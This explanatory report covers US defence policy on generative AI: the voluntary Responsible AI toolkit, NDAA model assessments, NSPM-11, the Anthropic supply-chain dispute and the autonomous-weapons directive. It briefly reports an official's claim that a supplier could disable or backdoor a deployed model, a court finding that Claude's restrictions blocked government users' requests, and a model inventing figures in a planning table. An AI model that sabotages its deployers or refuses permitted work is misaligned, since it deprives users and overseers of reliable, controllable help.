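The biggest addition is a prescreening guide, used at the start, that helps a team decide whether generative AI is the right technology. The team building the planning tool might decide to calculate sailing times in a spreadsheet and use a language model only to draft the text around them. That would have prevented the mistake about the minesweepers, provided the model copied the spreadsheet's figures correctly.

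A team that still wants to use generative AI then goes through much the same stages as before. The CDAO added or changed some questions and included 33 more tools for problems specific to generative AI. At first, teams had to work from a separate document because the office had not yet added the new material to the web form. The team again produces a set of answers and plans for dealing with risks, which it must update as the tool changes.

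The major is not a project leader and would have no reason to complete either version of the toolkit before asking GenAI.mil for a table. Whoever ran the GenAI.mil project could have completed one for the whole platform, but if they did, the department does not appear to have published the result. The platform launched without formal training or a comprehensive guide, which suggests that the toolkit's questions about user training had little influence.

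### Whether anyone has to complete it

Completing the toolkit is voluntary across the department. A footnote in the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s...* (2024) quotes the CDAO's description of it as "a voluntary process". Yet CDAO's *Responsible AI* states that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is "aligned with" the ethical principles. Together, these statements make alignment compulsory but the main method of demonstrating it optional. Neither names an outside reviewer to check a team's answers.

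Other documents give the toolkit some force. In its 2024 guidance, the U.S. Army told organisations to test generative AI tools in a controlled environment and said the tools may need guardrails "in accordance with" the toolkit. A strict reader could take this as an order to use the toolkit when designing guardrails, but probably not as an order to complete the whole assessment. The Marine Corps requires a risk framework but lets commands choose one other than the toolkit. A commander or a contract could also make the toolkit compulsory for a particular project.

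The CDAO also encourages whole organisations to assess themselves. Its *Pathway to AI Readiness* includes the question "Is there a clear line of accountability for AI-generated outputs and decisions?" A headquarters that answered honestly might find that nobody had decided who signs off a comparison of plans, and it would still have to fix that itself.

The rules for testing are firmer. Courtney cites a 2024 manual from the department's operational test office, which requires the government's test data to be independent of the data a contractor used for training. If the planning tool's developer had trained it on ten past exercises, the government could not use those exercises to show that the tool worked. But each service decides how much evidence is enough, and none has to accept another's results.

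*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how these documents fit together. Daniel Lugo and James Davis, researchers at Purdue University, invented an AI project and an ordinary software project and followed both through the planning phase of the department's process for buying software. At each step they checked whether the rules gave a program office explicit, partial or no help. The rules worked well for general cybersecurity and for delivering software in pieces. They gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing a model's history, and what to do when a model's performance drifts.

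Supplementary documents, including the toolkit, filled some of these gaps. But because they are outside the main process, program offices have to rely on "inconsistent local interpretation". The study analyzes texts and does not measure what offices do in practice, though it helps explain how two headquarters could buy similar planning tools and test them very differently without either breaking a rule.

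### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published its evaluation of the CDAO on 14 November 2024. It had planned to examine the office's policies and AI purchases, but focused on the policies after finding problems with them. It did not test whether project teams used the toolkit.

The main problem was delay. The deputy secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive defining the CDAO's powers. Two years after that deadline, the directive was still a draft, and so was an instruction covering data and AI work across the department. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policy. An official there said everyone would understand the rules once the directive came out.

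In the meantime, the rules confused even the people in charge. The CDAO and the chief information officer's staff disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and each worried that the other's responsibilities overlapped with its own. The DoD Inspector General also found more than 60 authoritative documents still assigned to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO in early 2022. The drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of them, leaving the rest assigned to offices that no longer existed.

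The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It denied that the lack of a traditional implementation plan was hindering the department, but conceded that the Inspector General had a "credible claim" that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI. The CDAO supplied implementation guidance for its 2023 strategy, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation on that guidance. The recommendation on the directive and the instruction stayed open.

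The directive seems to have followed soon afterwards, since Courtney cites it as Directive 5105.89 and dates it to 2024. The instruction is harder to find. Lugo and Davis's list of documents that software programs may use as of November 2025 doesn't include it. The list doesn't cover all department policy, but leaving out an instruction on AI would be odd. Since the CDAO changed its name in November 2026, many more documents have an outdated owner on the cover.

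### Responsible AI in the January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth gave "Responsible AI" a different meaning in his strategy of 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the Department of War rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. It also requires models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and this requirement became the "any lawful use" contract clause. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying models.

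The 2020 principles mostly cover how the department develops, tests and controls its systems, while Hegseth's passage is mainly about which models the department buys and on what terms. The two overlap a little, because ideological tuning is a kind of unintended bias, at least from the department's point of view. A benchmark for objectivity could also help staffs if it measured how often a model invents facts. The made-up figure of four days for the minesweepers was not a truthful answer, but it had nothing to do with ideology, the problem Hegseth singled out.

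Hegseth did not repeal or mention the five principles. The department's 2020 news story *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection, but archiving the article does not cancel the policy. The principles are more vulnerable to another of Hegseth's orders, which told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance, plainly including the toolkit, into line with the strategy. An official revising the toolkit would have to reconcile its long list of tests with Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

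Some of this will be hard to reconcile. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove obstacles. He also wanted the latest models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release. That would give staffs better models sooner, but a planning section that had spent months learning where one model goes wrong might have to start again with its successor. He told the CDAO to measure usage and effect on the mission, and said future funding would depend mainly on those measures. A tool that planners use every day would score well on usage even if they rarely checked its output.

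### What section 1533 adds

Three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, Congress had made model assessment a legal requirement in the annual defense act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the Secretary to set up a team led by the head of the CDAO, with members from the services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and other offices. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing, security and ethics, and create a process for reviewing and approving uses. The level of assessment must depend on the risk of the use, so a tool that compares war plans should face harder tests than one that drafts award citations.

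| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary names lead organisations for AI in different fields |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team closes and a successor takes over |

The framework must include "compliance with ethical principles", but Congress did not say which ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) interprets this as a reference to the department's own principles. If so, the 2020 principles now have some statutory support, but the department wrote them and could presumably change them.

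A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and support either military activities, such as operations and planning, or the department's administration. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil almost certainly qualifies, but a tool one brigade built for 40 planners does not, even if its commander relies on it more than most people rely on GenAI.mil.

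Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the assessments, because the law now requires them. It might be able to waive an individual test that the team writes into the framework, since that test would be the department's own rule.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied to keep the section in the final act, argues that oversight of military AI "can't be ad hoc" and that the team will be a lasting body responsible for it. Assessment is now compulsory for the largest systems, as the group says, but Congress did not require that a system be withdrawn if it does badly. The Secretary must complete the assessments and brief the defense committees on progress. The official leading the team is also responsible for speeding up AI adoption.

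Section 1533 places no duty on staff officers, but a good assessment could show them how often a model invents figures when it compares plans. They would then know how much time to set aside for checking. The framework is not due until June 2027, and the assessments may take until 2028.

### Whether the principles slowed useful tools

Hegseth's language implies that idealism had been holding the department back. Courtney argues more mildly that the 2022 plan suited a department at peace and that the 2026 orders require "trust at speed". In 2023 the CDAO called the idea that Responsible AI impedes the forces "a common objection" and rejected it. The best evidence for the objection is Hicks's view that year that most commercial language models could not yet comply with the principles. Anyone who accepted that view would have kept those models out of operational planning.

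Hicks may have been right about the models of 2023, in which case the principles delayed tools that were not yet useful for that work. Hegseth named no tool that the five principles had kept from the forces, and other causes of delay are better documented, including the obstacles Task Force Lima listed. Courtney reports that security approvals routinely take three to six months or longer in all three military departments.

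There is more evidence that the principles lacked force, though they supposedly governed every deployment. The toolkit was optional, its users set their own benchmarks, and the CDAO's web form kept no record of who had completed it. The office overseeing responsible use was badly understaffed. The department gave a general-purpose chatbot to three million people without first publishing the uses for which it had found the model reliable.

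Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that a compulsory form soon becomes a box-ticking exercise, which Hicks wanted to avoid, and that a small team with a harmless tool shouldn't have to answer the same questions as a weapons program. These are good reasons to keep most of the toolkit optional, but weaker reasons to exempt a tool that ranks plans for a commander from any compulsory test.

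The two complaints are compatible. A careful team with no pass mark can keep testing for months, while a hurried team can skip the toolkit. A short compulsory test for planning tools, with a published maximum error rate, would probably have been quicker for the careful team and would have stopped the hurried team from fielding an untested tool.

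## Uses forbidden by law, presidential order or contract

A higher authority can forbid a use of a model even when a staff has an approved platform, permitted data and a careful reviewer. President Biden banned certain uses in 2024, Congress has set a policy on nuclear weapons, and AI companies have written limits into their contracts. In 2026 the Trump administration rescinded Biden's bans and set out to remove the companies' limits.

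### Biden's bans

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules. The framework covered AI used as part of a "national security system", a legal term that includes information systems for intelligence work and for the command and control of forces. The classified network a staff would use to plan a real escort operation almost certainly qualified, but an unclassified chatbot used for award citations probably did not.

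The framework contained nine prohibitions. Most concerned the treatment of individuals, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone. Three affected advice to commanders or to the president:

- Casualty estimates. Agencies could not use AI to estimate collateral damage and casualties before an attack unless they had rigorously tested the system for that use and trained personnel oversaw the estimates.
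- Machine-only reports. Agencies could not circulate a report or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that let the reader recognise this.
- Nuclear decisions. Agencies could not remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The rule on machine-only reports required only disclosure, which a sentence at the top of the page could provide. The rule would have been useful to joint staffs, which the services' own labelling rules may not cover.

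However, the word "solely" left a large gap. If the major preparing the brief on the strait had forwarded the model's table untouched, the commander should probably have received a warning. Even then, the major could have argued that the table was also based on the staff's notes. If the major had corrected the four days for the minesweepers, the table would no longer have been purely machine-written and the warning would arguably have been unnecessary, even though the ranking would still have come from the model.

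### Safeguards for high-impact uses

Biden's officials allowed other risky uses under certain conditions. They called a use "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, civil liberties or safety, among other things. An AI comparison of plans would probably have met that test if it led a commander to order an armed escort. Officials also presumed that a use was high-impact if AI alone produced finished intelligence analysis. Such analysis was allowed if it carried a warning label, but the safeguards for high-impact uses still applied.

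Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start applying the safeguards. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write a risk assessment showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI. It had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where feasible, have it evaluated by people who had not helped develop it. It also had to train users in the system's limits and expected failures, counter automation bias, and make clear who was accountable.

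These duties resemble the questions in the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, but unlike the voluntary toolkit, they were compulsory, though the framework had a procedure for waivers. One duty that could have helped the major directly required agencies to monitor each system's performance and give the results to its operators. A planner who knew that a tool had invented one figure in thirty, for example, would have had a good idea of how long to spend checking a table of sixty figures.

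The framework was still in force when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and when Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy a month later. For about five months, officials worked under both a presidential order to assess risky uses before starting them and a strategy in which Hegseth treated delay as the greater danger.

### The four pillars of Memorandum 11

President Trump ended that conflict on 5 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". In a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, his officials called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for dangerous dependence on single suppliers. Trump arranged the new policy under four pillars:

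- Adoption. Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give national security personnel the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation. They should draw on commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers, choose technology "optimized for their intended use", and customise or build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. No company or adversary may have the ability to disable, degrade or materially change a system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
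- Accountability. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

Commanders are responsible for their people's compliance with these limits and with privacy law. If an intelligence section used a model to compile unlawful files on Americans, its commander could not blame the software or the analyst who wrote the prompt. This duty does not cover accuracy, so a commander who chose the escort because of an invented sailing time would have made a bad decision but would not have breached the accountability pillar.

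The limits on surveillance and censorship mostly repeat existing law, since they bar surveillance that was already unlawful. The word "unauthorized" may add a little, because surveillance can be lawful in principle but lack the required approval. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change more neutrally, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

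Biden's framework set out what an agency had to do before a risky use of AI, while Trump's NSPM-11 mostly left that to later documents. NSPM-11 does still require testing, and a commander who is personally accountable has good reason to be careful.

### Safeguards without a successor

The table compares the earlier safeguards that mattered most for staff advice with NSPM-11 and with other rules that cover some of the same subjects.

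| Safeguard in the 2024 framework | Counterpart in NSPM-11 | Other rules that partly cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on reports based solely on AI | None | Army and Marine Corps labelling rules |
| Testing and trained oversight for casualty estimates | General duty to test | The department's five ethical principles |
| Human in the loop for informing nuclear decisions | None | None in the enacted policy on AI and nuclear weapons |
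| Risk assessment before each high-impact use | None | Section 1533 assessments of major systems, due by 2028 |
| Evaluation by people outside the development team | General duty to test | The test office's rule on independent test data |
| Measures against overreliance on AI | Training in AI's limitations | Service courses and guidance |
| Monitoring results given to operators | None | The voluntary toolkit |

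Some of these safeguards may return. Trump gave the White House budget office and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. He told them to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the budget office's rules for other federal systems, which require testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses. Following those rules closely would restore much of what the White House removed in June.

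A classified annex was due on the same day, and standard methods for testing national security AI were due a month later. Only staff officers cleared to read the annex can use any guidance it contains. Trump also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons.

The loss of the warning on machine-only reports is the one most likely to affect a staff, because nothing in NSPM-11 indicates that the warning will be replaced. A commander who wants such a warning can order one with almost no effort.

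### Nuclear decisions

In the annual defense act for 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists several safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The others concern how weapons function and how the forces confirm that an order is genuine.

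Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped to develop the act's section on AI and nuclear weapons, says the section ensures that final authorisation stays under human control. That is a generous reading of a short statement of policy in which Congress wrote "should" and included no penalty, spending limit or procedure for checking compliance. An official who ignored the section would still be defying stated US policy, which is serious.

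Congress wanted positive human action in executing a president's nuclear decision, but this doesn't cover the advice the president receives beforehand. Suppose a staff officer asks a model to summarise reports of a possible missile launch and rank the president's options for responding. If the president then chose one and people carried out the order, there would have been the human action Congress wanted, even if the summary had left out the one report that suggested a false alarm.

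Biden's framework was broader because it covered "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. The officer's summary would have been critical to informing the decision, so a person would have had to stay involved. The framework did not define what that person had to do, and it might have been enough for someone to glance at the summary before passing it on. Since June 2026, neither NSPM-11 nor section 1638 has required even that. Secret nuclear procedures may well be stricter.

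In the same section, Congress endorsed the "considered use" of AI to protect early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, which strongly suggests it did not want to keep AI out of nuclear staff work. It also urged particular care that AI not put the country's most critical strategic assets at greater risk.

### The "any lawful use" clause

A supplier's contract can also forbid uses that the law allows. Most AI companies publish usage policies, which list things customers agree not to do with a model. If the department accepts such a policy, a staff officer who has probably never seen the terms can break the contract without breaking any law.

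In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered the department's acquisition chief to put language allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that passed in early July.

The clause means that the supplier can't object to a lawful use, but it does not give a staff officer permission to do anything. Department rules still apply even where no law covers a use. For example, putting a crew's medical notes into GenAI.mil might be lawful in some circumstances, but the Marine Corps forbids it.

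The clause also makes the department's own rules more important, because any restriction beyond the law now has to come from the government. When a company's policy banned a use, the contract might still have prohibited it even if an officer overlooked a gap in military policy.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic would not accept the clause in full. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

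In the autumn of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three months.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second implied it was essential to national security.

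Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". No agreement followed, and the department's chief information officer told its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

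### The reasons on each side

The department's main argument was about authority. Hegseth said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and Michael objected to terms that constrained it "beyond what is in the law". Congress, the president and commanders answer for military decisions in ways a company does not, so on this view a company that dislikes a lawful use should argue for changing the law.

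Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. This is the department's best operational point, because a headquarters with an urgent decision cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers to become available. However, the problem applies only to the two restricted uses, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

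Michael's other concern was sabotage. In a four-page memorandum, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that a hostile company might hide biases or "backdoors" in it. The evidence before Lin did not support this. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and could not see what users typed. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining distrust was based on Anthropic's public criticism and on a remark by an Anthropic executive about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

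Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A model's developer is well placed to judge its reliability, but that judgement soon goes out of date. Models have improved a great deal since January 2026, while a contractual ban stays in place until both sides agree to change it.

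Anthropic's case on surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, a staff supporting troops in an American city might ask a model to combine public posts with purchased location records and list everyone who has attended a protest. The department might be able to obtain each item lawfully, but it would learn far more about those people from the finished list than from any one item. Whether compiling the list is lawful could be a hard question, and NSPM-11 forbids it only if it is unlawful or if nobody with authority has approved it. Anthropic's limit would have been a clearer barrier, at least for a list long enough to count as mass surveillance.

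The concern is reasonable, but here Anthropic was asking the department to accept a private company's view of what the law ought to cover, and the department had some grounds for calling that policymaking. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department rather than to companies, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto.

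### Where the dispute stands

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

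The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

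Lin had treated the refusals as a smaller matter. In her court, the government's lawyers kept citing an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that it would. Morse relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

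Neither case is likely to bring Claude back to a planning staff soon. Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its own suppliers, so Anthropic could win both cases and still have no contract. The department has another reason to avoid suppliers with limits like Anthropic's, because NSPM-11 has a rule on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

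### Whether the limits would have affected staff advice

The two disputed limits would have affected almost no staff advice. The major's comparison of three plans doesn't select a target, fire a weapon or involve surveillance of Americans. Summarising foreign intelligence was expressly allowed. Neither limit ruled out drafting an order, checking a supply plan or looking for weaknesses in the escort option.

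The limits would have caused problems only in borderline cases. The list of protesters is staff work, and a commander of troops in an American city might well ask for something like it. A model that recommends targets to an officer is not conducting autonomous warfare if the officer really decides. The limit would have applied if the recommendations had gone straight to weapons that attacked without further human action, but the model would then no longer have been giving advice.

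Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see what the department did with Claude. A staff could have crossed a limit, and so broken the contract, without the model stopping it. The limits depended on the department's own people knowing about them and choosing to comply, as did the Army's advice to "distrust and verify".

The department's response to the dispute has affected far more staff officers than the limits would have. The department never added Claude to GenAI.mil, and staffs using the Maven Smart System had to switch to other models and learn those models' weaknesses, in some cases during a war.

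The "any lawful use" clause does not guarantee that a model will answer. Developers train models to decline some requests, and the contract does not undo that training. Even without contractual limits, a model could refuse to estimate losses among the escorts or give only a vague answer. The major would notice a refusal and could try another model or do the estimate by hand. A vague answer is more dangerous because it could go into the table as "manageable".

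## What Directive 3000.09 covers and where advice falls

Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare covered weapons that attack without further human action. The department has had a policy on such weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to every part of the department, including the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, which the Army's guidance on chatbots may not cover.

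Michael Horowitz, who led the revision of Directive 3000.09, called it "not a major policy change" and said it prohibited no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The department may therefore build and use autonomous weapons if it meets the directive's conditions on design, testing and approval. A few definitions determine whether any of those conditions apply to software that only gives advice.

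### Whether a newer version exists

In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Secretary to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's four pillars. The White House text does not specify which provisions should change, and it does not mention advisory tools in relation to the update.

No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. Drawing on the Washington Post, the Xinhua reporter Tan (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the government had not released one by late September. A delay would not be surprising, because Trump's 90-day deadline allowed little more than 60 working days, while the department's normal procedure allows 160 for a new issuance.

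The Secretary could also have changed the directive without publishing the change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the annual defense act for 2024 requires him to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The committees would not necessarily make that notice public, so it is safest for a staff to assume that the 2023 text still applies.

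One hint about where the revision might go comes from United Nations talks in Geneva in September. Tan reported that US and Russian diplomats there pushed to delete several safeguards from a draft text on autonomous weapons. One would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before a strike, and others concerned predictability, reliability and ethics. Tan describes several provisions of the 2023 directive as similar to the deleted ones. The resemblance is closest on reliability and ethics, since the directive has no general requirement for a person to review each target. A negotiating position is also weak evidence of what the department will write in its own policy.

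### What the directive applies to

The applicability clause covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems at every stage, from the first design through testing and purchase to use in operations. It includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The force can be lethal or non-lethal, and kinetic, such as a missile strike, or non-kinetic, such as jamming. The clause then excludes seven things:

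- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided missiles
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems"

Whether Directive 3000.09 covers staff advice depends on the meaning of "weapon system". The directive does not define the term, and its glossary refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms. Past editions of that dictionary describe a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed to make them self-sufficient. This description is broad enough to include a radar or a crew as well as a missile, but it still requires at least one weapon.

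Because the directive excludes cyberspace, it would not cover a program that chose and attacked enemy computer networks by itself, even though such a program would be acting rather than advising.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

After somebody has switched it on, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" even if no operator does anything more. Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and engaging it means using force against it. A weapon that an operator can watch and override is still autonomous if it can select and engage targets when the operator does nothing.

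A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be a discrete set, such as a particular flotilla, rather than a general class, such as one model of tank or aircraft. Suppose an officer orders a missile battery to attack four boats that have just left a harbour. The officer has selected a specific group, so a missile that attacks only those boats is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead orders the battery to attack any boat of the same model, and the missiles find the boats themselves, the missiles are working as autonomous weapons.

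The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons allows them to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, prioritize selected targets, determine when to fire, and home in, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage.

These definitions classify weapons by what an operator decides, regardless of the technology in the weapon. A weapon running on simple rules from the 1980s can be autonomous, and one with a very capable model can be semi-autonomous. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

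### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Hicks required both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive gives no scale for measuring them. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

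According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of each shot. A captain might exercise that judgment over a ship's missile defences by switching on the automatic mode when an attack is likely and no airliners are near. A weapon that hunts patrol boats among fishing vessels would probably need more human involvement, because the two are easier to confuse and the ship usually has more time.

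The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive people using autonomous capabilities had always kept an operator "in the loop". That description is fair for semi-autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service informally labels "human in the loop", but not for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets after activation with no further human action. The department may keep a person in every decision to fire, but the directive does not require it.

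The human-judgment requirement is also mainly about design. A separate paragraph on conduct requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive therefore places a duty on a commander who orders an attack with such a weapon, but no similar duty on the staff officer whose paper persuaded the commander to attack.

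### The senior review

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons both need realistic testing and a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review unless they have a mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, although the Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons.

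For a proposed weapon, the process runs as follows:

1. The organisation developing the weapon decides whether any of its modes is autonomous. If none is, the weapon skips the senior review. Department guidance is supposed to require a written record of that decision.
2. If the weapon is autonomous, the organisation checks three more exemptions. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks. Another covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In both cases the targets must be materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. The last covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.
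3. It checks whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon. A new version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what officials approved.
4. If no exemption or earlier approval applies, the organisation sends a request to the under secretary for policy before formal development. A working group of officials from across the department supports the reviewers.
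5. A weapon that passes goes through a second review before fielding, which means making it available for operational use. Tests and exercises are not fielding, but putting a prototype into operational use is.

If the officials refuse, the department may not develop or field the weapon. The two reviews involve slightly different people and require different evidence.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
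|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its training and its doctrine make it possible |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
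| AI ethical principles | Plans exist for complying with them | Deployment and use will comply |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The 2023 revision added the working group, a flow chart of the process, and the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst, told Breaking Defense that the exemption made an armed robot dog easier to develop, provided the robot fired only in self-defence and only at equipment.

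In cases of urgent military need, any of the three officials responsible for approval may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. A weapon that receives a waiver must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

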